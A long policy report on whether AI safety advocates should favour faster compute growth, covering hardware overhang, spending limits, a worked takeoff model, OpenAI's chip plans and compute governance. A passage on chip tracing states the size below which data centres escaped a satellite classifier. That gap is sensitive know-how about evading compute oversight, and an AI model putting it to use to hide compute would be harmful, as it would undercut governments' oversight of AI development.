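# Should AI safety advocates push for faster compute growth?

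## Compute growth, hardware overhang and what advocates could push for

Compute is the calculating capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, measured in arithmetical operations. The compute used for the most capable systems has grown several-fold a year since 2020. People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to welcome this growth. Some have argued that faster growth in computing hardware would make the arrival of advanced AI more gradual, or easier for governments to oversee. Others think it brings the danger closer and makes it harder to contain, and in 2026 many of them are campaigning to slow or stop hardware growth.

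Both camps talk about timelines and takeoff. Timelines are how long it will be until AI can do most human cognitive work. Takeoff is the period from AI that can do a sizeable share of that work to AI far beyond human ability, and people call a long takeoff slow and a short one fast. A single policy could shorten timelines and lengthen takeoff. For example, doubling the world's chip output might make takeoff start four years sooner but last six years instead of two. People dispute whether more hardware has that effect, but someone can consistently want both more compute and a slower takeoff.

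### Effective compute

Developers use compute to train models and to run them, which is called inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it does well on its training material. Inference happens each time a person asks the finished model something or sets it a task. Training takes far more chips than running one copy of the model. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips to train and perhaps eight to run. If so, the chips that trained it could afterwards have run about 1,250 copies at once. The same reader estimated that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed for training by nine but for inference by only three, so the gap grows with every generation. These are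 one person's rough numbers, but the gap is real, and it explains why so many arguments about sudden change depend on the hardware already in place when a new kind of model first works.

How much a developer can achieve with its chips depends on more than their number. The usual accounting multiplies three terms:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given capability needs, and it rises as methods improve. If a developer triples its spending, buys chips that give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar and finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9. Spending multiplied by price-performance gives physical compute, which is measured by counting operations.

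We have decent measurements of those two terms. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of those runs 3.5× a year. It estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures fit together well, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in physical training compute and better chips for the rest. Estimates for algorithmic efficiency are much less reliable.

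Spending per training run makes the larger contribution, but it cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long without exceeding the resources of the companies that pay for it and eventually those of the whole economy. The spending limit is the most that the leading developers can or will spend. Once they reach it, growth has to come from better chips, better algorithms or a larger economy.

Chips improve less smoothly than an annual rate suggests. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the dollars spent on them, so its figure changes when buyers switch to a new generation, which may be long after engineers designed it. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. A longer series gives a similar rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers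 the company's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that performance in 16-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled about every five. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 40% a year. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years.

### Three senses of hardware overhang

People who argue for faster hardware growth often warn about a "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang", meaning compute that is available or could be obtained quickly but is not yet used for the most capable AI. They worry that if a large overhang builds up, AI could advance suddenly when developers start using it. The term has at least three meanings, and people regularly talk past each other because they mix them up.

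The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term "hardware overhang" familiar, used it for a situation in which the world already has far more hardware than human-level AI needs when somebody finds the software for it. The hardware's owners could then run vast numbers of copies at high speed from the first day. Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" for the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by training with more compute. One could measure this in powers of ten of training compute. Another usage, common in discussions of takeoff, compares the compute that the first human-level AI uses with the much smaller amount that later designs might need.

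| Sense | The gap | What faster improvement in chips does to it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Bostrom | Between the hardware at hand when somebody finds the software for human-level AI and the hardware that the software needs | Widens it, unless the extra hardware also brings the discovery forward enough to offset this |
| (b) Stein-Perlman, for AI Impacts | Between what developers have trained and what they could quickly train | Widens it for as long as they leave the new capacity unused |
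| (c) Later designs | Between the compute that the first such AI uses and what more efficient successors need | Widens it, if algorithms improve no faster than before |

The last row follows from the identity. Suppose that human-level AI takes 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that the best methods anyone will ever find are 10,000 times as efficient as today's. If physical compute grows 100-fold by the time such AI arrives, methods will have improved 10-fold and could still improve another 1,000-fold on the same chips. If physical compute grows 250-fold instead, methods need to improve only 4-fold, so AI arrives sooner and methods could still improve 2,500-fold. So with more hardware, human-level AI arrives with less efficient software that has more room to improve. How much this matters depends on how fast AI systems could then make the remaining improvements to their own algorithms,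 a process called a software intelligence explosion.

So better chips by themselves tend to enlarge the overhang in every sense, which is a problem for anyone who wants them in order to shrink it. Developers shrink (b) by using more of the compute they can get, and one that trains on all of it has nothing in reserve, whether chips improve quickly or slowly. Spending sooner can also shrink (a) if it leads to the software being developed earlier, when there is less hardware. It doesn't shrink (c), which grows with any addition to physical compute, however it is funded.

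The size of (b) is uncertain even if the number of chips is known. At one extreme, Stein-Perlman writes, a developer could immediately turn a large sum of money into a proportionately more capable model. At the other, money beyond some point would be nearly wasted, because nobody knows how to run training at a scale far above anything tried before. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he does not know where. He also notes that such a gap can build up without a legal restraint, since a sudden rise in funding or a fall in the price of compute would also let developers scale up quickly.

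### What "faster" could mean in practice

Advocates who wanted faster compute growth would have to push for a specific measure, and the options affect different terms of the identity, with very different delays.

Research on transistors, packaging or memory improves the price-performance of chips. Users benefit only when a new generation ships in volume, so money spent on this research today would take some years to have an effect.

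Subsidies for chip factories, such as those in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, increase the number of chips the industry can make and hold down prices during a shortage. They work slowly because a factory takes years to build.

Electricity supply and building permits determine how soon owners can switch on the chips they already have. In a Bloomberg column excerpted in The Week's *Data centers*, Chris Bryant warned that AI companies could end up "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms". Those unused chips would be a hardware overhang in the most literal sense, and faster grid connections would remedy it.

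Private investment raises the spending term directly. An advocate could encourage it by praising large investment plans, lobbying for loan guarantees or tax relief, or joining a company that is raising money.

Moving existing chips from other work could also give frontier AI more compute without new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of it belongs to cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer with enough money, or a government with enough authority, could redirect some of that compute to training.

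Many arguments on this subject conflate spending sooner and using chips sooner with making chips improve faster. If a company that will never spend more than $100 billion on a training run reaches that sum in 2030 instead of 2034, it has more compute for four years. After 2034 its spending is the same either way, and the only remaining difference is what the company and its rivals learned in the meantime. Spending sooner therefore uses up a finite reserve, whereas the gain from faster chip improvement keeps growing. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, it is about 54 times as large after ten years; at 1.6× a year, it is about 110 times as large. That gain also goes to everyone who buys chips, including small firms, hostile states and anyone trying to stay under a regulator's threshold, while a large company's decision to spend early mainly affects that company and those racing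 it.

Spending and chip improvement are not entirely separate. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, so a surge in spending probably speeds up chip improvement somewhat. In a shortage, though, extra money may just raise prices, so that a dollar buys less compute.

### Compute growth in late 2026

That last possibility is realistic. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole year totaled $720–740 billion, up from more than $640 billion when first issued in January. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* figures, gives a slightly lower total of $207 billion for the quarter, most of it for chips and server sites.

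Compute has grown about as fast as one would expect from the growth in spending and price-performance. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An 84% rise in spending and a 49% gain in price-performance would together give 2.7×, which is close given that capital spending also covers land and buildings. Growth was about 6× in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

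The compute of newly sold chips is growing 2.5× a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs is growing 5× a year. If both rates held for three years, the compute in the largest run would grow eight times as much as the compute of newly sold chips. Frontier training can outpace the supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of them or running for longer, but not indefinitely. Inference needs the same chips, and its demand for them is growing, although software and hardware improvements make the available compute go further. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6×.

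The companies have also begun to spend more than they take in. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the money left after investment, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they had minus $45.2 billion, according to figures relayed by Finance.ua, and Alphabet, Google's parent, was planning to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Firms of this size can borrow a great deal, so they have not reached their spending limit. But the next increase depends on what lenders and shareholders think of AI, whereas profits funded earlier ones.

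Memory supply limits compute growth, as well as money. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's memory chips, and AI chips need large amounts of a fast and expensive type. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). As a seller, it has reason to exaggerate scarcity, but buyers are acting as if they believe it. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes contracts of up to five years with 25–30% paid in advance, and some prices ten times those of a year ago. The industry's capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory, should grow by only 50% from 2026 to 2028. AI companies can get more of the existing supply by outbidding makers of phones and games consoles, but until new factories open in 2028, extra spending will mostly raise prices. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell,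 2026) raises the later risk of overcapacity. If demand for AI fell just as those factories opened, there would be plenty of cheap hardware and few people using it.

Electricity is the other bottleneck. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that US data-centre developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts of grid connections, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of that. Much of the rest was never real demand, because developers file the same project with several utilities and speculators file for sites they do not control. When the utility Exelon began to require financial commitments, its high-probability load fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11. Building private power plants is of limited help. Some large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, according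 to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, and off-grid plants need many of the same scarce components as the grid, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*.

Projects are slipping as a result. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald notes. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, blames shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition. Goldman Sachs, cited by The Week, estimates that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. Although the plans are inflated, half of them could still amount to a lot of construction. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and expects Meta's Hyperion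 site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site known today.

The US midterm elections then added a political risk, because several states may now impose moratoria on data centre construction. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity were newly at risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). On November 5, two days after the vote, US stocks lost about $3 trillion in value, with chip and AI companies leading the fall. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributes the fall to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centres.

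*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) argues that this explanation gets the order of events wrong. AI shares were already falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The timing partly supports this argument, since the four big spenders lost nearly $900 billion in value after their quarterly reports and before election day. But it does not explain why the larger fall came when it did, and investors could easily have been worried about both permits and revenue. The cause matters considerably for compute growth. If the problem is permits, companies will wait or build in another state or country, and the chips will be installed somewhat later. If investors have stopped believing in the revenue, spending itself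 will shrink, and granting more permits will not restore it.

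## For acceleration: reaching the spending limit before advanced AI arrives

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It expected AGI to be dangerous as well as useful, and wanted a gradual transition so that people and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and bring in regulation. It planned to release a series of steadily stronger systems and learn from each, so that it would never have only one chance to get things right.

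*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) quotes a reason Altman gave for wanting AGI to arrive soon as well as gradually. He wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that takeoff could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. They expected that if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate and takeoff would be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

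Altman did not say which kind of overhang he meant, and his claim is more plausible in Bostrom's sense (a) than in Stein-Perlman's sense (b). Sense (a), which he may have meant, is the hardware that already exists when somebody finds the software. Chips get cheaper every year, so there would be less hardware in the world if AGI arrived in 2030 than if it arrived in 2040. Sense (b) compares the models developers could quickly train with the models they have already trained, and short timelines might well make this overhang larger. In 2023 the leading developers were spending a small part of what they could eventually raise. If AGI had arrived within a couple of years, most of that money would still have been unspent, and developers could have multiplied their compute many times over during takeoff.

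### Using the overhang before it grows

Hadshar and Lintz tried to state the argument well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own, although neither of them worked at OpenAI or fully accepted it. They concede that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be safer still, since the world would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it, but they argue that this combination is less likely. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. A later group of leaders might be larger, more divided and less careful. They also suggest that the supply of compute might jump later, for example because of advances in computing technology, a sudden influx of capital, or the end of a moratorium on large training runs.

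They want takeoff to be continuous as well as slow, partly because of how developers hope to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One plan is to use each generation of models to help align the next, as GPT-5 might for GPT-6. A model probably can't help much in checking a system far more capable than itself, so a sudden jump could make the plan fail. The argument also depends on the premise that safety researchers and regulators can do more with a year during takeoff than with a year before it.

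Hadshar and Lintz conclude that it might be good for the leading developer to "use up all of the available overhang", even though AGI would then come sooner. This looks best if it shortens timelines only moderately or lengthens takeoff a lot.

A reader of their post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can only choose whether to accelerate. The reader then imagined two worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard whatever anyone does, and acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, humanity's chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. The reader made these numbers up, and the advantage of acceleration comes almost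 entirely from the assumed 50%. But the choice is a bet that overhangs have a large effect on takeoff, as the example suggests. If the effect is small, acceleration only reduces the time left before advanced AI arrives.

The bet also depends on developers slowing down later. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that coordinating to slow down at critical junctures would probably be important, and Hadshar and Lintz imagine leading companies doing so once tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares OpenAI's position to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat.

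Neither OpenAI nor Hadshar and Lintz asked for more chips. Hadshar and Lintz name advances in computing technology as one way the overhang could grow. OpenAI even suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Both treat hardware as improving at its own pace, and propose building AGI before it has improved very much. If hardware improves faster, more unused computing power will be available at any given date, which is the outcome they hope to avoid. Another reader of the post suggested slowing hardware progress instead, on the grounds that chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow it down for everyone.

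### Spending to the limit

The case for more hardware also works only if spending on compute has a limit and developers could reach it before takeoff.

Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from rising budgets. Proponents of acceleration worry that AI will become able to do a large share of human work while developers are still spending far less than they could. Its success would then attract money, and budgets would surge just when each increase in capability is most dangerous. If developers had already reached their spending limit, compute could grow only as chips improved and the economy expanded, so takeoff would be slower.

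This version of the argument does support making more hardware, though it supports more chips of the present kind rather than better ones. A developer that brings its spending forward by several years has to buy chips that would otherwise have come later, and somebody has to build factories and power supplies for them. Memory is so scarce in late 2026 that a push for spending would achieve little without an earlier push for supply.

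Gloor (2023) sets out the premise of this argument in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, though he opposes the conclusion. He divides the growth of training compute into two phases. During "ramp-up", the largest training runs grow because developers are willing to spend more and because each dollar buys more compute. Once compute is "ramped up", the largest runs cost as much as the leading developer is willing to pay, so they grow only as hardware gets cheaper and, to a small extent, as the economy grows. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, the compute of the largest runs would grow about 1.5× a year instead of 5× if spending stopped rising.

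Gloor adds that larger training runs now can make takeoff slower later only if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, needs so much compute that it arrives after ramp-up. If it arrives during ramp-up, faster progress now mainly shortens timelines. Developers will still have plenty of room to increase their spending, so takeoff will be about as abrupt as it would have been otherwise.

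In Gloor's view, anyone who uses the argument to oppose restrictions on training must therefore defend one of two claims. The first is that transformative AI is out of reach during ramp-up, which he thinks requires unwarranted confidence in long timelines. The second is that things will probably go badly if it comes during ramp-up, but the gains in other scenarios make up for this. He doubts the second claim because we might still be fine if we slow down too early, but might not recover if we slow down too late. If transformative AI is more than a decade away regardless, people who evade the restrictions cannot yet build anything catastrophic. An advocate of acceleration would reply that slowing down early is harmful if it leaves a large reserve of spending for later. But this again assumes that takeoff will come after ramp-up if developers hurry, which is the point in dispute.

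Gloor takes seriously one thought experiment that favors acceleration. If somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier, AI would be more capable today, but alignment researchers would have had a relevant system to study for all that time. He thinks we would plausibly prefer that world to ours, but gives two reasons for not applying the lesson to the present. First, we do not know that further scaling will stop short of transformative AI. Second, researchers learned an unusual amount from GPT-3, because it supported several assumptions about how AI would develop and made new kinds of alignment experiment possible, and they may learn less from the next large model.

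### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when bringing spending forward would help. The inputs are invented, but the growth rates for spending and chips are only slightly lower than recent ones. Spending starts at 1/27 of its limit and grows 3× a year, so it reaches the limit after three years. Chips improve 1.35× a year and algorithms 3× a year. Takeoff starts when effective compute reaches 100 times today's level and ends when it reaches 1,000,000 times.

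While spending is growing, effective compute grows 3 × 1.35 × 3 = 12.15× a year. It reaches 100× after 1.84 years and about 1,800× after 3 years, when spending hits its limit. From then on only chips and algorithms improve, so growth falls to 1.35 × 3 = 4.05× a year. Effective compute reaches 1,000,000× 7.52 years from the start, so takeoff, the time from 100× to 1,000,000×, lasts 5.68 years.

In general, let g, p and a be the yearly growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithms. Let L be the spending limit, S the effective compute at which takeoff starts and E the effective compute at which it ends, all as multiples of today's level. If takeoff starts before spending reaches its limit and ends afterwards, then

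start = log S ÷ log(g × p × a)

end = log(E ÷ L) ÷ log(p × a)

The table compares the original case with two kinds of acceleration. Its last column gives the reserve, the factor by which developers could still increase their spending when takeoff starts.

| Case | Takeoff starts (year) | Takeoff ends (year) | Length (years) | Spending reserve at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: spending grows 3× a year, chips improve 1.35× | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.68 | 3.6× |
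| Spending grows 9× a year to the same limit | 1.28 | 7.52 | 6.24 | 1.6× |
| Chips improve 2× a year | 1.59 | 5.87 | 4.28 | 4.7× |

Bringing spending forward lengthens takeoff, and better chips shorten it. In the formulas, the growth rate of spending affects only the start date, because developers will have reached the spending limit by the end of takeoff however quickly they got there. The improvement rate of chips affects both dates, but it affects the end date more because the improvements have more years to compound and spending is no longer growing alongside them.

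This supports the argument, but less strongly than its advocates might hope. Faster spending lengthens takeoff by 0.56 years (about seven months) because takeoff starts earlier and ends at the same time. The extra time comes at the beginning, when AI is least capable. The two paths are identical from year 3 onwards, so faster spending adds no time with the more dangerous systems near the end of takeoff.

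Spending early does more good if developers would otherwise hold back and then rush. Suppose they keep spending flat until takeoff starts, see what AI can do, and then increase spending 9× a year until they reach the limit. Takeoff then lasts 4.23 years, from year 3.29 to year 7.52, and spending rises 27-fold in the first eighteen months. Compared with that, spending early makes takeoff two years longer and removes most of the surge. This scenario may have been a reasonable fear when investors paid little attention to AI, but it fits late 2026 badly, when the largest technology companies are already spending more than they take in.

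The same arithmetic can express Gloor's condition. If takeoff needs much less compute, starting at 10× today's level and ending at 200×, it ends before spending reaches its limit. Faster spending growth then shortens takeoff, from 1.20 years if spending grows 3× a year to 0.83 years if it grows 9× a year. If takeoff instead starts at 10,000× and ends at 1,000,000×, spending reaches its limit before takeoff starts, and takeoff runs from year 4.23 to year 7.52 at either growth rate. So faster spending growth helps only in a middle range, where takeoff would otherwise start before spending reaches its limit and end well after.

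We do not know whether we are in that range, and the opportunity may be passing. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A day of agent work may be worth less than a day of human work, and the measurements are OpenAI's own. Still, if AI is beginning to do a sizeable share of cognitive work, takeoff is starting while spending is still rising. In this example, a push that begins after takeoff has started cannot lengthen it, because the start has already passed and the push can only leave the end where it is or bring it forward.

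The example leaves out two important things. One is that AI can speed up AI research. Constantin's figures suggest that this takes a lot of compute, since by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the company's public prices. If extra compute makes algorithms improve faster, early spending brings forward the end of takeoff as well as the start. Early spending also means that takeoff starts with less refined algorithms. By then they have improved 7.6-fold in the original case but only 4.1-fold if spending grows 9× a year, so AI systems have nearly twice as much left to find. Estimating how much this feedback shortens takeoff would require more elaborate models.

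The other omission is that a push may raise the spending limit as well as bring it closer. Money spent on AI produces products, revenue and political support, which make it easier to raise more money. If spending grows 9× a year and the limit also doubles, takeoff ends at year 7.03 and lasts 5.74 years, hardly longer than with no push. If the limit rises more than about 2.2-fold, the push makes takeoff shorter. A push that sped up chip improvement would have a similar effect. If extra chip sales raised the rate of improvement from 1.35× to 1.5× a year, with the limit unchanged, takeoff would last 5.75 years. Advocates therefore need to bring spending forward while leaving both the limit and the rate of chip improvement nearly unchanged, which large investment programmes seldom do.

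### Altman's chip plan

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI's statement, news broke that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising as much as $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The news gave people reason to ask which kind of acceleration he wanted.

Critics said the plan contradicted OpenAI's own argument. Altman had justified building AGI soon by arguing that a growing compute overhang would make takeoff more dangerous, but he now proposed to increase the world's supply of compute enormously. In the critics' view, the plan would speed up the growth in compute that he had given as the reason to hurry.

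One defender replied in an online discussion that Altman's plan made slow takeoff more likely. In a slow takeoff, AI that falls somewhat short of AGI already has large economic effects, and investment in hardware rises into the trillions before AGI arrives. AGI would then enter a world full of capable AI systems and have less of an advantage over the rest of that world. On this view, an unbuilt chip factory is a kind of overhang because an AGI could quickly build it, so it is safer for people to build it first.

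A critic answered with two thought experiments. If the next century of technical progress happened overnight, we would have extremely powerful AGI tomorrow, and takeoff would be very fast. If everyone hibernated for twenty years and then resumed where they had left off, AGI would come twenty years later and takeoff would be just as fast. So there is no general rule that AGI arriving sooner means a slower takeoff. Speeding things up slows takeoff only if it leaves some bottleneck alone and speeds up everything else, so that AI then advances only as fast as the bottleneck allows. People who worry about a compute overhang mostly think that the bottleneck is chips, so by their own reasoning they should strongly oppose a large increase in the supply of chips.

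After this, the defender gave up most of the general claim, admitted getting carried away with the idea that everything could be an overhang, and suggested that the plan was largely aspirational anyway. I find no answer to the critic's point in the rest of the exchange.

Another defender, who worked on AI chips, compared Altman's plan with a world in which investors ignore AI for twenty years while chips keep getting cheaper. Compute would then cost 256 times less, so $7 trillion worth would cost $27 billion, and somebody could train a dangerous system almost by accident. The defender argued that if companies instead build chips now and use each one immediately, developers learn from every increase in scale. The critic replied that the plan should be compared with the same world without the extra factories, because OpenAI was already doing well and AI did not need rescuing from neglect. The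 critic added that new factories would make whatever sold best, including chips flexible enough to run very different kinds of AI. The defender conceded that the plan would make takeoff faster, but denied that it would cause a "fast takeoff" in the usual sense of one too quick for people to respond to.

The critics have the stronger argument. The defenders' points support using chips as companies make them, which nobody had questioned. A $7 trillion programme would do much more than bring forward spending that was coming anyway. It would probably raise the spending limit and make chips cheaper for everyone, both of which shorten takeoff in the worked example.

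OpenAI did not build the factories. It had considered about a dozen, which established manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung would have run, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD*. By October 2024 it had dropped the plan "for now" because of the cost and time required, unnamed sources told Reuters for *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). It turned instead to designing its own chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, for TSMC to make.

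That project has grown to a planned 10 gigawatts of custom chips, which OpenAI and Broadcom agreed to deploy between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled the first, an inference chip called Jalapeño, which it had taken from design to production in nine months with help from its own models. OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia for training. Broadcom's chief executive has claimed that early samples roughly halve the cost of inference compared with a typical AI chip, but HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* notes that all performance figures so far come from the companies themselves. If the claim is true, Jalapeño improves price-performance, though only for running models and mainly for one company. It could still add to training compute by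 freeing Nvidia chips that now serve customers.

OpenAI's leaders now talk about speed quite differently. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Constantin reports. Altman called for companies to "pace" AI development, which he said meant progressing more slowly than they could, not stopping, because safety work takes time and resources (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*). At the end of November he went further and asked for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent system may become, to be relaxed as safety measures improve. He made that request in an X post accompanying a company blog post, in which he wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according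 to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

In 2023, Altman hoped to make the transition gradual by starting early. He still wants a gradual transition, but he now hopes to get it by holding development back. OpenAI has not slowed its hardware plans to match. If it trains more cautiously while it installs gigawatts of new chips, the gap between what it has trained and what it could quickly train will widen, which is an overhang in sense (b). Customers' demand for inference may keep most of those chips busy, but OpenAI could move some of them, or the Nvidia chips they replace, to training whenever it decided that caution was no longer needed.

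## For acceleration: AI that needs much compute may be easier to govern

A second argument for more hardware is that AI is easier to govern if building it takes many chips. This would hold even if hardware had no effect on the speed of takeoff. If dangerous AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, only a few companies and governments can build it, in buildings that satellites can pick out. If it needs a few hundred, thousands of organisations could build it in ordinary offices, where outsiders would be less likely to notice. Scarce compute gives developers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, so on this argument, people who want AI to remain governable should want compute to be plentiful.

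This report pieces the argument together from claims that different people make for different purposes. The claim about scarcity comes mainly from critics of compute limits and from commentary on Chinese AI. The claim that small projects are hard to police comes largely from researchers who study how to enforce limits on AI, and many of them would reject the argument's conclusion.

### Why large projects are visible

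A developer can reach the effective compute a capability needs with many chips and crude methods, or with fewer chips and better methods. Relying on better methods has wider consequences because methods, unlike chips, can spread to others almost for free through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs.

The chips also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the supply chain to see how states could enforce an international agreement on AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory, and no rival matches its scale or yield. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. With so few factories, inspectors could follow each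 new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. As a last resort, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for large data centres has located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

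The more of those chips sit together, the easier they would be for inspectors to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. A satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. That is one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who tried to hide a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

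AI that needs a lot of compute is probably easier to govern. But the supply chain is just as concentrated when compute grows slowly, and a campaign to build many new factories might bring in more manufacturers. Faster growth helps governance only if it keeps dangerous AI dependent on large numbers of chips for longer.

Better chips tend to make AI harder to govern because they put each capability within reach of more people. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given capability, and the "performance effect" is that each of them gets more for the same money. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The largest investors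 still tend to reach each new capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

Suppose that a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today, that algorithms improve 3× a year, and that compute per dollar rises 1.49× a year, as Epoch AI estimates. In three years the same system will cost about $11 million. If compute per dollar doubles every year instead, it will cost less than $5 million. To offset this, the better chips would also have to slow algorithmic progress to about 2.2× a year. Spending more on today's kind of chip doesn't make each chip cheaper, so it helps if it slows algorithmic progress at all.

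### Chinese developers under export controls

The best-known evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency comes from China, where US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek used H800s, a weakened version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, and the reported training cost was under $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in one day. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the controls acted as a "selection pressure", forcing Chinese developers to find efficient methods that then gave them an advantage. It cites a RAND finding that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to run as comparable American ones.

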